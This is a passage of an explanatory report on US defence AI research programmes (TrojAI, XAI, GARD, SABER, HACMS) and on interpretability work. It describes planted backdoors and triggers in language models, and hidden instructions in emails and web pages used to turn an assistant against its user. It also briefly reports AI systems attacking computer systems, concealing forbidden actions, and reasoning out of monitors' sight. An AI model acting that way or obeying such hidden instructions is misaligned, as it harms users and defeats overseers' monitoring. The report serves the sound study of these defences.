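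The detector BAIT scored a perfect 1 in a 2024 round on language models. The test set contained only 12 models, but if half had backdoors, a random ranking would have only a 1 in 924 chance of separating them perfectly, so the score was almost certainly not luck. The larger problem was that the backdoors in that round were unusually reliable, because each trigger had to work more than 95% of the time to qualify. The testers later ran the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on models with less reliable triggers, which may still be enough for an attacker who can try them many times. Results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing.

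Removing a backdoor was harder than finding one. The testers scored each repair by multiplying the fraction of the trigger's success rate it eliminated by the fraction of the model's normal ability it preserved. A repair that cut a trigger's success rate from 90% to 9% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 76% would score 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The best method scored 0.97 on image models. On language models, the best entry scored 0.52, only slightly ahead of NIST's own example program, which scored 0.45.

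Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models. A model trained on images where cows mostly stand on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can wrongly flag this shortcut as a planted trigger. Many detectors needed substantial changes to work on a new type of model, and some image detectors did badly even on other image rounds.

The programme's manager, researchers and testers wrote the final report together, so it is not an independent assessment of TrojAI. Reese and colleagues are still frank about the failures. They call large language models a "security crisis" and say that nobody can yet be sure of having removed a backdoor completely.

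Reese and colleagues also thought TrojAI was "ending too soon". The programme had planned its early work around image classifiers, and suitable language models became available to it only in 2023. It held its first round on large language models in 2024, its final year of testing. An end date can stop a programme just as its subject becomes more important, even after an extension. Reese and colleagues expected other programmes at DARPA and IARPA to continue the work.

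The test sets have outlasted the programme. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) uses them to compare the accuracy and speed of new detectors, and describes the training, test and holdout sets as available for download. Researchers can compare their methods on the same models without training thousands of their own. But the once-secret sets no longer provide a blind test. Someone can adjust a detector until it does well on them, so a good score is weaker evidence that it works than it was when NIST held the answers.

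### IARPA in 2026

IARPA is still starting programmes, but its parent office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), has been shrinking. In June 2026, the acting director, Bill Pulte, removed about 50 ODNI staff within days (DiMolfetta, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*, 2026). A month later, he announced a 30% reduction in ODNI's staff (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026). It is unclear how many of these cuts were at IARPA. Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, also took on the White House's AI portfolio in October, which gives ODNI a direct link to AI policy.

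In April 2026, IARPA launched five AI research programmes using prototype agreements, which are more flexible than ordinary government contracts. In July it announced an online marketplace to connect companies with intelligence agencies (Edwards, 2026, *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement*). The marketplace may help agencies find useful products sooner, but someone other than the seller will still need to test them.

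## DARPA's explainable AI programme and what followed

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, known as XAI, ran from May 2017 to 2021. It funded AI systems that could explain their actions to users. Its first manager was David Gunning, who had earlier managed the programme behind the CALO office assistant. Matt Turek was leading XAI by the end.

### The bet on explanations

By 2016 neural networks were beating other methods at many tasks, but nobody could easily say why a network gave a particular answer. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem using the example of estimating a flat's rent. A formula that multiplies the floor area by one number and the number of bedrooms by another is easy to follow. A neural network mixes those inputs into new quantities, then mixes the results again. It may contain millions of these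 quantities, so nobody can read off how much an extra bedroom adds to the rent.

XAI's thesis was that researchers could make such systems explainable while keeping most of their accuracy, and that people would then work better with them. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the aim as "appropriate" trust, meaning that a user should rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation therefore fails if it persuades the user to accept a bad recommendation.

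DARPA expected teams to try three approaches. They could change a neural network so that its internal parts matched things people recognise, or use models that are easier to understand. They could also leave a model unchanged, observe how its answers varied with its inputs, and build a simpler model that imitated it.

Eleven teams developed explainable models and ways of presenting the explanations. They included UC Berkeley, Rutgers University and the company Charles River Analytics. Three others, Carnegie Mellon, SRI and BBN, had built systems for ARPA's speech programme some forty years earlier. Five teams worked on explaining recommendations to analysts, three on explaining the behaviour of robots or game-playing agents, and three on both. In a separate technical area, a team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval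 Research Laboratory was the outside evaluator. XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit, lists evaluation as a third technical area.

### Testing explanations on people

An accurate explanation can still be useless to its reader, so the teams had to run experiments on people. The Naval Research Laboratory's framework had four conditions: a system with full explanations, the same system with partial explanations, the same system with none, and a conventional system that could not explain itself. Researchers measured whether participants liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, did the task better, and knew when to trust it.

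The laboratory, which was not competing for the research money, left the testing to the teams in the first round. Each team chose its own problem and ran its own experiment, using the framework as a template. In TrojAI, by contrast, NIST ran every detector on models that the teams had never seen. XAI's looser arrangement made it hard to compare teams, because one with better results might have picked an easier problem.

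In a July 2021 briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek puts the total at 12,700 participants. About 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. Most participants were probably not the intelligence analysts and drone operators DARPA had in mind.

People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but Turek found that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially useful in unusual cases. They could also make people do worse, because interpreting them took mental effort. Letting users give the system advice, such as written rules for a self-driving car, raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did.

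Rutgers worked with GE Healthcare on software to detect collapsed lungs in medical images. The software explained each decision by showing similar images from its training data. In a user study, radiologists could predict the software's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. The examples had apparently taught them how the software behaved, which is useful for deciding when to trust it but doesn't necessarily help with diagnosis.

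Some explanation methods were useful without anyone reading the explanations. Berkeley built a tool that checked whether an image classifier was relying on the same sort of evidence it had used in training. With this check, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

### An agent with nothing to explain

Charles River's team began with an agent that played Amidar, an arcade game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent dodged enemies so neatly that it seemed to have a strategy. The team wanted to produce explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would otherwise have kept going".

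Druce and colleagues couldn't get sensible explanations out of their game-playing agent, and spent a long time looking for a bug in their own software. Then they tried removing the enemies, or marking parts of the board as already visited, and the agent's score fell sharply. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met without learning a general rule. They compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, and who can't say what would have happened in a different scene.

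This was awkward for the programme's thesis. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) cites a critic, Adamson, who says XAI assumed from the start that researchers could show how to explain AI decisions. The only accurate explanation for a move by the Amidar agent was that it had learned to make that move in that position. Still, the failed attempt to explain the agent exposed a serious weakness that its high scores had hidden.

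The team's final study used the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants defended a base with two groups of five marines and could hand one group to an AI helper. The researchers designed the helper to fail in about a third of the attacks. One hidden rule made it stop shooting whenever an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

Participants understood the helper better and scored higher after seeing explanations, but the team found no significant improvement without them. Some participants learned to lure enemies out of the bottom-left quarter so that the helper would keep working. This is good evidence that a true explanation can help people work with a flawed system. But the researchers had written the helper's flaws themselves, so each one followed a rule that could be stated in a sentence, unlike the Amidar agent's flaws.

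Participants also had a guided tutorial and read explanations aloud, which a busy operator is unlikely to do. Even so, some rejected correct explanations because no human player would fail that way. Others treated the helper as a person and said it was "scared of the big enemies".

An explanation can also mislead by describing the wrong thing. Suppose a vision system misses a pedestrian, and the explanation is that it would have seen someone in brighter clothing. Researchers who checked this only by brightening some pixels have not tested what happens when a person wears a yellow coat. Druce and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of shortcut led to false conclusions.

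### What lasted after 2021

The XAITK toolkit came from the software libraries that XAI's teams handed over at the end of the programme. Defence funding for explainable AI also continued. Charles River Analytics' *How to Trust AI on the Battlefield* lists related tools that the company built for other sponsors, including the Office of Naval Research and another DARPA programme, although some of that work may have overlapped with XAI.

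Evidence that the armed forces adopted XAI's tools is thin. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a short notice that the Pentagon's office for operational testing published that May, shows interest but not use. There is clearer evidence that XAI's work carried over to TrojAI. Carnegie Mellon's XAI team built a tool that helped people look for backdoors in image classifiers, and Turek reports that in September 2020 a person using it did better than the automated detectors of the time. The team also found that a different trigger could set off the same backdoor, so people other than the original attacker could exploit it.

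Research on explainable AI grew quickly during these years, but not only because of DARPA. Gunning and Aha describe interest rising as more people used AI systems they could not understand, and the main AI conferences were already holding workshops on the subject. Much of the new work left out the experiments on people that DARPA had required. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) analysed 97 papers from the previous five years that did include them, and found such tests "still rather sparse". A later review of more than 18,000 papers came to a similar conclusion, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*.

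### Did today's interpretability research come from XAI?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal parts to try to work out how the network produces its answers. Much of this work now concerns large language models, which were not among XAI's test problems.

Some of XAI's methods closely resemble it. BBN's team, which included researchers at MIT, matched individual neurons to concepts. If its system identified a bicycle in a picture, the explanation might be that the neurons for wheels and handlebars were active. But this method built on a 2015 paper by Zhou and colleagues, published two years before XAI began.

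Later researchers also started with neurons in image models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers explained such cases by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated things. They then trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixture into features that people could label. Oregon State's XAI team had also trained a second network, in their case to reduce an agent's decisions to a few features for experts to describe. Two groups with the same problem could easily have arrived at such similar methods separately.

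The researchers' affiliations offer less support for the idea that mechanistic interpretability descended from DARPA's programme. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set out what the field still has to solve. Most of them worked at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind or at small research organisations such as Apollo Research. MIT had researchers on both the DARPA programme and the paper, but a shared university is weak evidence of descent.

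The two kinds of research were also meant for different people. XAI was for those who use an AI system and may know nothing about how it works, whereas mechanistic interpretability is mainly for those who build or audit one. Mechanistic interpretability therefore probably developed largely independently of XAI, though both drew on some of the same earlier research. Tracing its citations and its researchers' training could still show that XAI influenced it more than this suggests.

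### DARPA's second attempt

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked DARPA to lead a new programme on interpretability, control and robustness. The reason given, as quoted by Breaking Defense, was that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", the same problem that had led DARPA to start XAI nine years earlier.

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from the defence and intelligence agencies, and on 1 June it announced the result, *AI Forge* (DARPA, 2026). DARPA developed AI Forge with the National Science Foundation and worked closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. AI Forge covers interpretability, tools for keeping AI systems within set limits, and resistance to deliberate attack, which DARPA had already studied in its GARD programme.

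Whereas XAI gave eleven teams four years each, AI Forge will have universities lead projects that last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3m or more, according to DARPA's request for information. By late August 2026, thirteen months after the Action Plan, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges or active projects. However, DARPA managers often spend months on a programme before any research starts.

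DARPA is also seeking proposals for CLARA, a separate programme to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* says proposals should demonstrate "logical explainability", which is close to XAI's idea of using models that are inherently easier to read.

### Anthropic changes direction

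Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction even though it has no programme end date. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

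One reason was that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Another was that the safety work had become more urgent. Companies monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning they write out, but Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why.

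The team now puts more effort into translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be worse. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

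DARPA had considered a cruder version of this idea for XAI, in which a second network would learn to write explanations much as other networks wrote captions for pictures. Such a network might produce plausible text that had little to do with the first network's decisions. The newer method partly checks for this by trying to reconstruct the activity from the description, though its training does not directly reward true descriptions. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

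Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues. So a research group can abandon a long-standing plan without being forced to by an expiring contract, and a permanent team can keep its staff and tools when it does. But Anthropic's team followed its earlier plan for years, and a DARPA-style gate with an outside test might have prompted the change sooner.

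The change could also be a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's confusing neurons. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the model's design make at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. If that holds for large language models, the original aim of understanding a whole network is more promising than it looked. DARPA says AI Forge is for foundational research, but a one-year project would leave little time to test whether it does hold.

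## DARPA's adversarial robustness programme and what followed

An adversarial example is an input altered so that an AI system misreads it, although a person would easily understand it. When DARPA (2019) announced its research on the problem, it described a case in which visual changes to a stop sign made a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit.

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme aimed to find defences that would work against whole classes of attack. DARPA published the call for proposals in February 2019, planned to start the four-year programme that December, and wound it down in the 2024 fiscal year.

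Attackers were well ahead when GARD began. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an attacker could often reduce an AI system's accuracy to that of random guessing, even on tasks where the system beat people. The most promising defence was adversarial training, which meant training a model on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), pointed out that this was slow and protected a model only against the type of change its developers had chosen. A model that could withstand slight changes to every pixel might still fail when someone put a sticker on the object. DARPA also acknowledged recent theoretical work suggesting that attacks on neural networks were inevitable.

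Hava Siegelmann managed GARD at the time of the call but left DARPA unexpectedly. Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over shortly before work began.

### Theory, defences and evaluation

GARD's theory teams were supposed to explain what makes a model vulnerable and, where possible, prove limits on the damage an attack could do. Its defence teams had to produce working software. An evaluation team would build a testbed, and a government evaluator would design the test scenarios and run the tests. DARPA barred any organisation from holding contracts for both research and evaluation.

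Draper counted about 15 partners. Intel led one team with Georgia Tech under a four-year contract. IBM, Google Research, MITRE, the University of Chicago and the security company Two Six Technologies also took part. Universities produced most of the defences, while companies did most of the work on testing.

Every defence team had to protect systems that recognise still images, and also chose to work on sound, video or both. The first phase lasted a year and tested systems with a single camera or microphone. The second and third phases lasted 18 months each. In the second, DARPA planned to use several sensors at once and stronger attacks, including some where the attacker could send inputs to the system and see its outputs. In the third, it planned to combine different kinds of sensor and let the attacker know everything about the model. At least one test in each phase would involve physical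 objects, because a defence that cleans up digital images may not work against a sticker on a real sign.

### What the scores measured

DARPA used two main scores for defences. When an attack lowered accuracy, the first score was the share of that loss the defence recovered. The second compared this recovery with that of an existing defence, usually adversarial training.

In an invented example, an image classifier is right 90% of the time without an attack and 10% of the time under attack, a loss of 80 percentage points. An existing defence raises its accuracy under attack to 30%, and a new one raises it to 50%. The new defence recovers 40 of the 80 lost points, so its first score is 0.5. The existing defence recovers 20, so the new defence's second score is 40 divided by 20, or 2.

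| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lost accuracy recovered | over 0.3 | over 0.7 | over 0.95 |
| Recovery relative to existing defence, images | over 1.3 | over 2 | over 3 |
| Recovery relative to existing defence, sound and video | over 1.3 | over 10 | over 100 |

The hypothetical defence would comfortably pass the first phase. To pass the final phase, it would have to keep the classifier correct more than 86% of the time under attack, almost as often as with no attack.

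The final target for sound and video, to do 100 times better than an existing defence, was odd. A defence can hardly recover more than all of the lost accuracy, so a team could meet the target only if the existing defence recovered less than 1%. DARPA evidently thought that current defences were almost worthless. If it had adopted a decent defence published outside the programme as the baseline, no team could have met the target.

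### The trouble with published attacks

A defence's high score means little if the attack was weak. GARD used only published attacks, including any published while it was running, and DARPA told the defence teams not to invent new ones. It also promised them ample notice of the test scenarios, whereas outside a laboratory the attacker usually gets to study the defence first.

As GARD was getting under way, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and got past all of them, as they reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The defences' inventors had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with a particular defence in mind, but not thoroughly enough. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind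 of test.

In the invented example, a defence might keep the classifier's accuracy at 80% against standard attacks but only 20% against an attack designed to beat that defence. Its recovery score would be 0.88 against the standard attacks, enough to pass the second phase, but 0.13 against the tailored attack, which would fail the first phase.

DARPA warned in its call that a weak attack could distort one of the measures, and the evaluation team was allowed to adapt published attacks to each scenario. Google Research also compiled a collection of defences with known faults so that researchers could practise finding the faults. This was a sensible response to Tramèr and colleagues' findings, because it trained people to find faults, which a testbed could not do for them.

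### How close GARD came to a guarantee

GARD's final scores against its targets do not seem to be public. In March 2024 Matt Turek, by then deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the programme, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical and digital attacks, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). That may well be true, but state-of-the-art defences can still fail against many attacks.

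Draper was more cautious. In Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, a podcast episode from 2023, he doubted that anyone could find "one defense that will be perfect forever". His aim was much more modest than a guarantee. He hoped that developers would share a common set of tools, so that when someone found a fix for a new attack, everyone could install it quickly, as people do with ordinary software.

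Draper also said that practice had got ahead of theory. Cryptographers can estimate how much harder a longer key makes a code to break. Nobody could yet make a similar calculation for an AI model, and he thought the field was still far from being able to.

Guarantees do exist for a narrower problem. Some defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer. A typical limit is 8 steps on a pixel's 255-step brightness scale, or about 3%, so the proof would not cover a sticker on a stop sign. Researchers had such defences before GARD started, but even this small problem remains largely unsolved, according to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Position*.

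### The tools in 2026

DARPA wanted GARD's software to remain in use after its funding ended. DARPA (2021) released the main tools to the public about halfway through the programme, and Draper said in 2023 that he expected IBM and Two Six to keep working on them after 2024. DARPA also gave some of the technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which helps the armed forces adopt AI. It had requested $10m for GARD for the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025.

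Two Six's testbed, Armory, let researchers run a defence against a set of standard attacks and repeat the test under different conditions. The original version last changed in January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. Its developers now tell anyone outside GARD to use a successor, which, according to *Armory-library* on GitHub, makes the programme's techniques available to general users. They called the successor actively developed, but at the end of August 2025 its latest release dated from June 2024. That release came just before GARD's last fiscal year ended, so Armory probably depended on DARPA's money.

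The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a collection of attacks and defences that Armory uses, has done better. IBM created it before GARD, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* quotes Draper as saying the programme "made it better". People still use ART, and pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counts about 27,700 downloads in a month, although automated systems account for some.

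But upkeep of ART, a widely used security tool, has slowed too. In June 2026 its latest version was still the one from July 2025. Beam's *Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained?* (2026) puts the last code change in November 2025 and classifies the project as "dying", while OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* records some activity that December. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists critical security flaws in a component for running tests automatically, affecting every version up to the latest.

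IBM has also worked with the Chief Digital and AI Office on a hardened version of ART for military uses such as drones and surveillance, as DATAWorks' *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes. This is the clearest sign that the Pentagon built on something from GARD.

The programme's main public dataset, APRICOT, helps researchers test whether printed patches can fool systems that detect objects. In December 2025 DARPA's *GARD* page still listed both APRICOT and Google's collection of faulty defences, with no indication of whether anyone was updating them. Updates matter less for APRICOT, because researchers can use a fixed set of images for years, but Google's collection will become less useful as defences change.

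### SABER

In March 2025 DARPA launched SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a two-year programme to build a red team. A red team attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, the team will assess ground vehicles and aircraft that use AI and that the military could deploy within one to three years.

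SABER covers only military systems, which GARD had excluded, and it pays for research on new attacks, which GARD's teams could not develop. The most important difference is that SABER does not aim to develop better defences. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the reason for the change is that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the conditions. Nobody knows how dangerous those attacks would be in the field.

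The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, planned two nine-month exercises, one with a ground vehicle and one with a drone. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) sets out a score for the red team that combines how badly it disrupts the system with how much time and money it needs to do so. By the last experiment of each exercise, the score should be 40% above its starting point. The red team could therefore succeed while every system it tests remains as vulnerable as before, because fixing the weaknesses it finds is left to others.

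SABER has a different aim and different managers from GARD, and is only loosely linked to GARD's tools. Bastian's slides cite ART beside a statement that military red teams have no adequate tools, so he apparently regarded ART as a starting point at best. AI Forge, a programme of one-year university projects that DARPA announced in June 2026, is closer to GARD's original aim because it covers resistance to deliberate attack.

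### A harder problem

GARD's plan covered images, sound and video, with text optional. Much of the field has since moved to large language models, and Rando and colleagues argue that this has made the problem harder to define, solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress.

Everyone can agree that an attack on an image classifier has succeeded when the model labels a picture of a cat as a dog. An attack on a language model may aim to make it produce something harmful, and people disagree about what is harmful. Researchers often use another language model to judge the output, but that model can also be wrong or open to attack. Attackers can also write whatever they like, so there is no equivalent of the 3% limit on changes to a pixel. Automated methods found the strongest attacks on image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues report that skilled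 people still do better against language models, which makes thorough testing slow and expensive.

Rando and colleagues also consider two objections to their view. One is that the field may only look stuck because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. The other is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that the second may be true of typical attacks, but say that resistance to the worst ones has barely improved. Two of the paper's four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on the 2020 study of thirteen failed defences, so the two papers are not independent assessments of the field.

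Google has run into the same problem with tests. Its Gemini models can read emails and web pages for a user, and someone can hide instructions in them to make the model act against the user's wishes. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that many academic studies still test defences only with attacks that take no account of the defence. Google therefore tests its own defences with attacks adapted to them.

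### What GARD's end changed

GARD ended on schedule, not because the research had failed, and its central question was still open. A funder starting today might not choose the same design, since it relied on published attacks and left out most of what language models do. But the problem has become more important, so the research was still worth continuing when the programme ended.

The end of GARD probably changed little for research on defences as a whole. Universities and companies were working on the problem before GARD, and companies such as Google and Anthropic now have products to protect. Some of GARD's university teams may have had to drop the subject when the funding ended, but researchers elsewhere carried on.

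The shared tools suffered more. Rando and colleagues recommend that, to understand the problem, researchers study small, precisely defined versions of it, where they can compare methods and measure progress. Armory was built for such comparisons, and keeping it up to date would have cost far less than another GARD. Companies have good reason to test their own models, but much less reason to pay for a public testbed that would also show how their defences compare with a competitor's.

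## How formal verification outlived DARPA's HACMS programme

GARD never came close to guaranteeing that an attacker could not fool an AI model. HACMS, the DARPA programme that Kathleen Fisher started in the early 2010s, came much closer to guaranteeing the security of ordinary software. Its researchers used formal verification to rebuild the software of a small drone and a helicopter, and professional hackers then failed to take over either. HACMS ended in 2017, but DARPA has kept funding the same line of research through successor programmes.

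### What the attackers were given

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is the fullest account. Fisher had led the programme and the other two worked at DARPA, so they were not neutral judges, but the tests they describe were hard to pass. The hackers on the red team came from the research firm Draper and the security company AIS, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016). According to the 2017 paper, they could not touch the vehicles, but they could read all the source code and design documents. Fisher says in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they even took part in design meetings. GARD's defences, by contrast, faced only published attacks.

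The red team first spent six weeks trying to hack the original vehicles. It connected to the quadcopter drone in mid-flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the flying. The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack it, but the red team reached its flight-control computer.

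Every researcher on the programme could examine the quadcopter, whose software was open source, but only Boeing's engineers could work on the helicopter. So the researchers tried each technique on the quadcopter before Boeing applied it to the helicopter. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* puts the cost of the aircraft work at $18m over four and a half years.

HACMS had three 18-month phases, each ending with another red-team test. In the first, the researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a programming language designed to rule out memory errors, such as writing data past the end of its allotted space. Attackers often use these errors to run their own instructions. The researchers proved that the drone's software had no such errors and that it would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials.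 They also proved that every valid message reaching the drone would eventually be acted on, although an attacker could still jam the radio. The red team had another six weeks to attack the drone and found no way in.

The second phase was more realistic, because manufacturers can rarely replace all of a vehicle's software. The researchers put unverified camera software on the same computer as the verified code that communicated with the ground station, with a barrier between them. When the red team again failed to break in from outside, the researchers gave it full control of the camera's side of the barrier. The red team wrecked the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get past the barrier. The helicopter passed the same test, and its flight tests took place 18 months ahead of schedule.

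The last phase added attacks from insiders and suppliers. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) describes a flight with attacks from rogue camera software and from a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The helicopter lost some subsystems but flew safely. DARPA was confident enough to attack the helicopter in flight with at least one person on board. DARPA says there were two test pilots, while *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions only a safety pilot, who never touched the controls, on the flight of February 2017.

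In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON and invited the hackers there to attack it. They failed too, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), one of the researchers behind seL4, the software that provided the barrier.

### What seL4's proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer's memory and which can talk to each other. If it works correctly, a hacker who takes over the camera software is stuck there. The researchers could therefore leave the camera software unverified, which saved them an enormous amount of work.

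Verifying even a small kernel takes a lot of work. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Fisher and colleagues report that its developers spent two person-years designing and writing it, 11 proving it correct and another nine improving the tools they used. seL4 is only slightly slower than a comparable unverified kernel, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message between two programs, against 206.

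seL4 was not a product of HACMS. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian laboratory that later became part of Data61, had already built it, and its existence was one reason DARPA thought the programme could work. HACMS tested whether verified software could protect a real vehicle, which was a much better defined question than most AI safety programmes have been able to ask.

The red team was skilled and could not find a way in, but one may still have existed. A proof is stronger evidence because it covers every possible input, but it applies only to the properties researchers specified and only if their assumptions hold. HACMS assumed, for example, that the hardware worked correctly.

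CompCert, a verified compiler, shows how much a proof's assumptions matter, because its proof did not cover everything a user would have relied on. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported that a testing tool had found 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a part that its developer had not verified and in its model of the hardware. The tool found no errors in CompCert's verified middle section, but it found some in the same section of every other compiler it tested.

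### Who has to want the result

After a successful test, software gets into military vehicles only if their operators want it, the office that buys their equipment finds the money and writes the software into the requirements, and a contractor can build it. A technology that a military service adopts as a "program of record" gets a place in that service's long-term budget. DARPA says a technology may instead go to civilian companies first, which can make it better and cheaper before the military buys it.

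Someone also has to pay for maintenance, which is especially demanding for verified software. When a programmer changes the code, the old proof may no longer apply, and someone with the right skills has to repair it. In 2017 this work fell to the Data61 researchers who had developed seL4. The kernel was open source, so a company could benefit from their work without paying for it.

DARPA says it starts planning transitions before a programme begins. In HACMS, Boeing was involved from the start, so the researchers had a manufacturer ready to try their methods. In the final phase, the researchers worked with the teams behind other military systems, including small ground robots, driverless trucks, satellites and networked weapons. Each collaboration produced a report on which HACMS tools could help, and some also produced a demonstration.

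Fisher and colleagues hoped that the military would begin to require proofs in its contracts. Companies would then have a reason to hire the necessary experts, who could also make safer pacemakers and insulin pumps. In a later defence act, Congress told the Pentagon to study HACMS's tools but did not require contractors to use them.

DARPA also had an office to help managers with transitions. According to DARPA, it arranged field trials and ran a "boot camp" where managers could build relationships with the armed services. But managers still had to do much of the persuading themselves. In a question-and-answer session with companies and researchers, an official said this took so much effort that only one or two programmes could be expected to complete the transition (DARPA, 2024).

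DARPA's answer was a Transition Council, which can approve more money for a programme that has solved its technical problem but needs help to spread the result. This may keep useful work from stopping too early. But DARPA may also keep paying after a programme has answered its research question, because nobody else has yet agreed to take over.

### The GAO's review

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well DARPA managed these transitions in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015). The GAO looked at 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. It could not work out what share had led to a transition, because DARPA defined and tracked transitions inconsistently.

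The GAO then studied a random sample of ten programmes and identified four factors that helped. The two most important, military or commercial demand and a link to a subject of sustained interest to DARPA, were usually apparent when a programme began. The other two, working closely with potential users and meeting clear technical goals, became apparent later. Ten cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered, but they give some reason to think a programme's chances depend partly on what DARPA funded before it.

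The GAO also criticised DARPA for making transition a secondary priority. The agency left transition to programme managers but gave them little training, and its regular reviews did not consistently check their transition plans. DARPA also mostly avoided the Pentagon's transition schemes, saying their requirements were hard to meet within a three-to-five-year programme. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) reported the GAO's warning about a "valley of death", where new technology gets stuck because buyers want something more mature than researchers have produced.

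The GAO recommended regular checks on transition plans, more training and wider publication of technical data from finished programmes. The Pentagon replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition at programme reviews, and that training tailored to each programme suited managers who stayed only a few years. The GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as "not implemented".

HACMS, which was still running, had clear technical goals and close contact with potential users, but much less demand from people with money to spend.

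### The successor programmes

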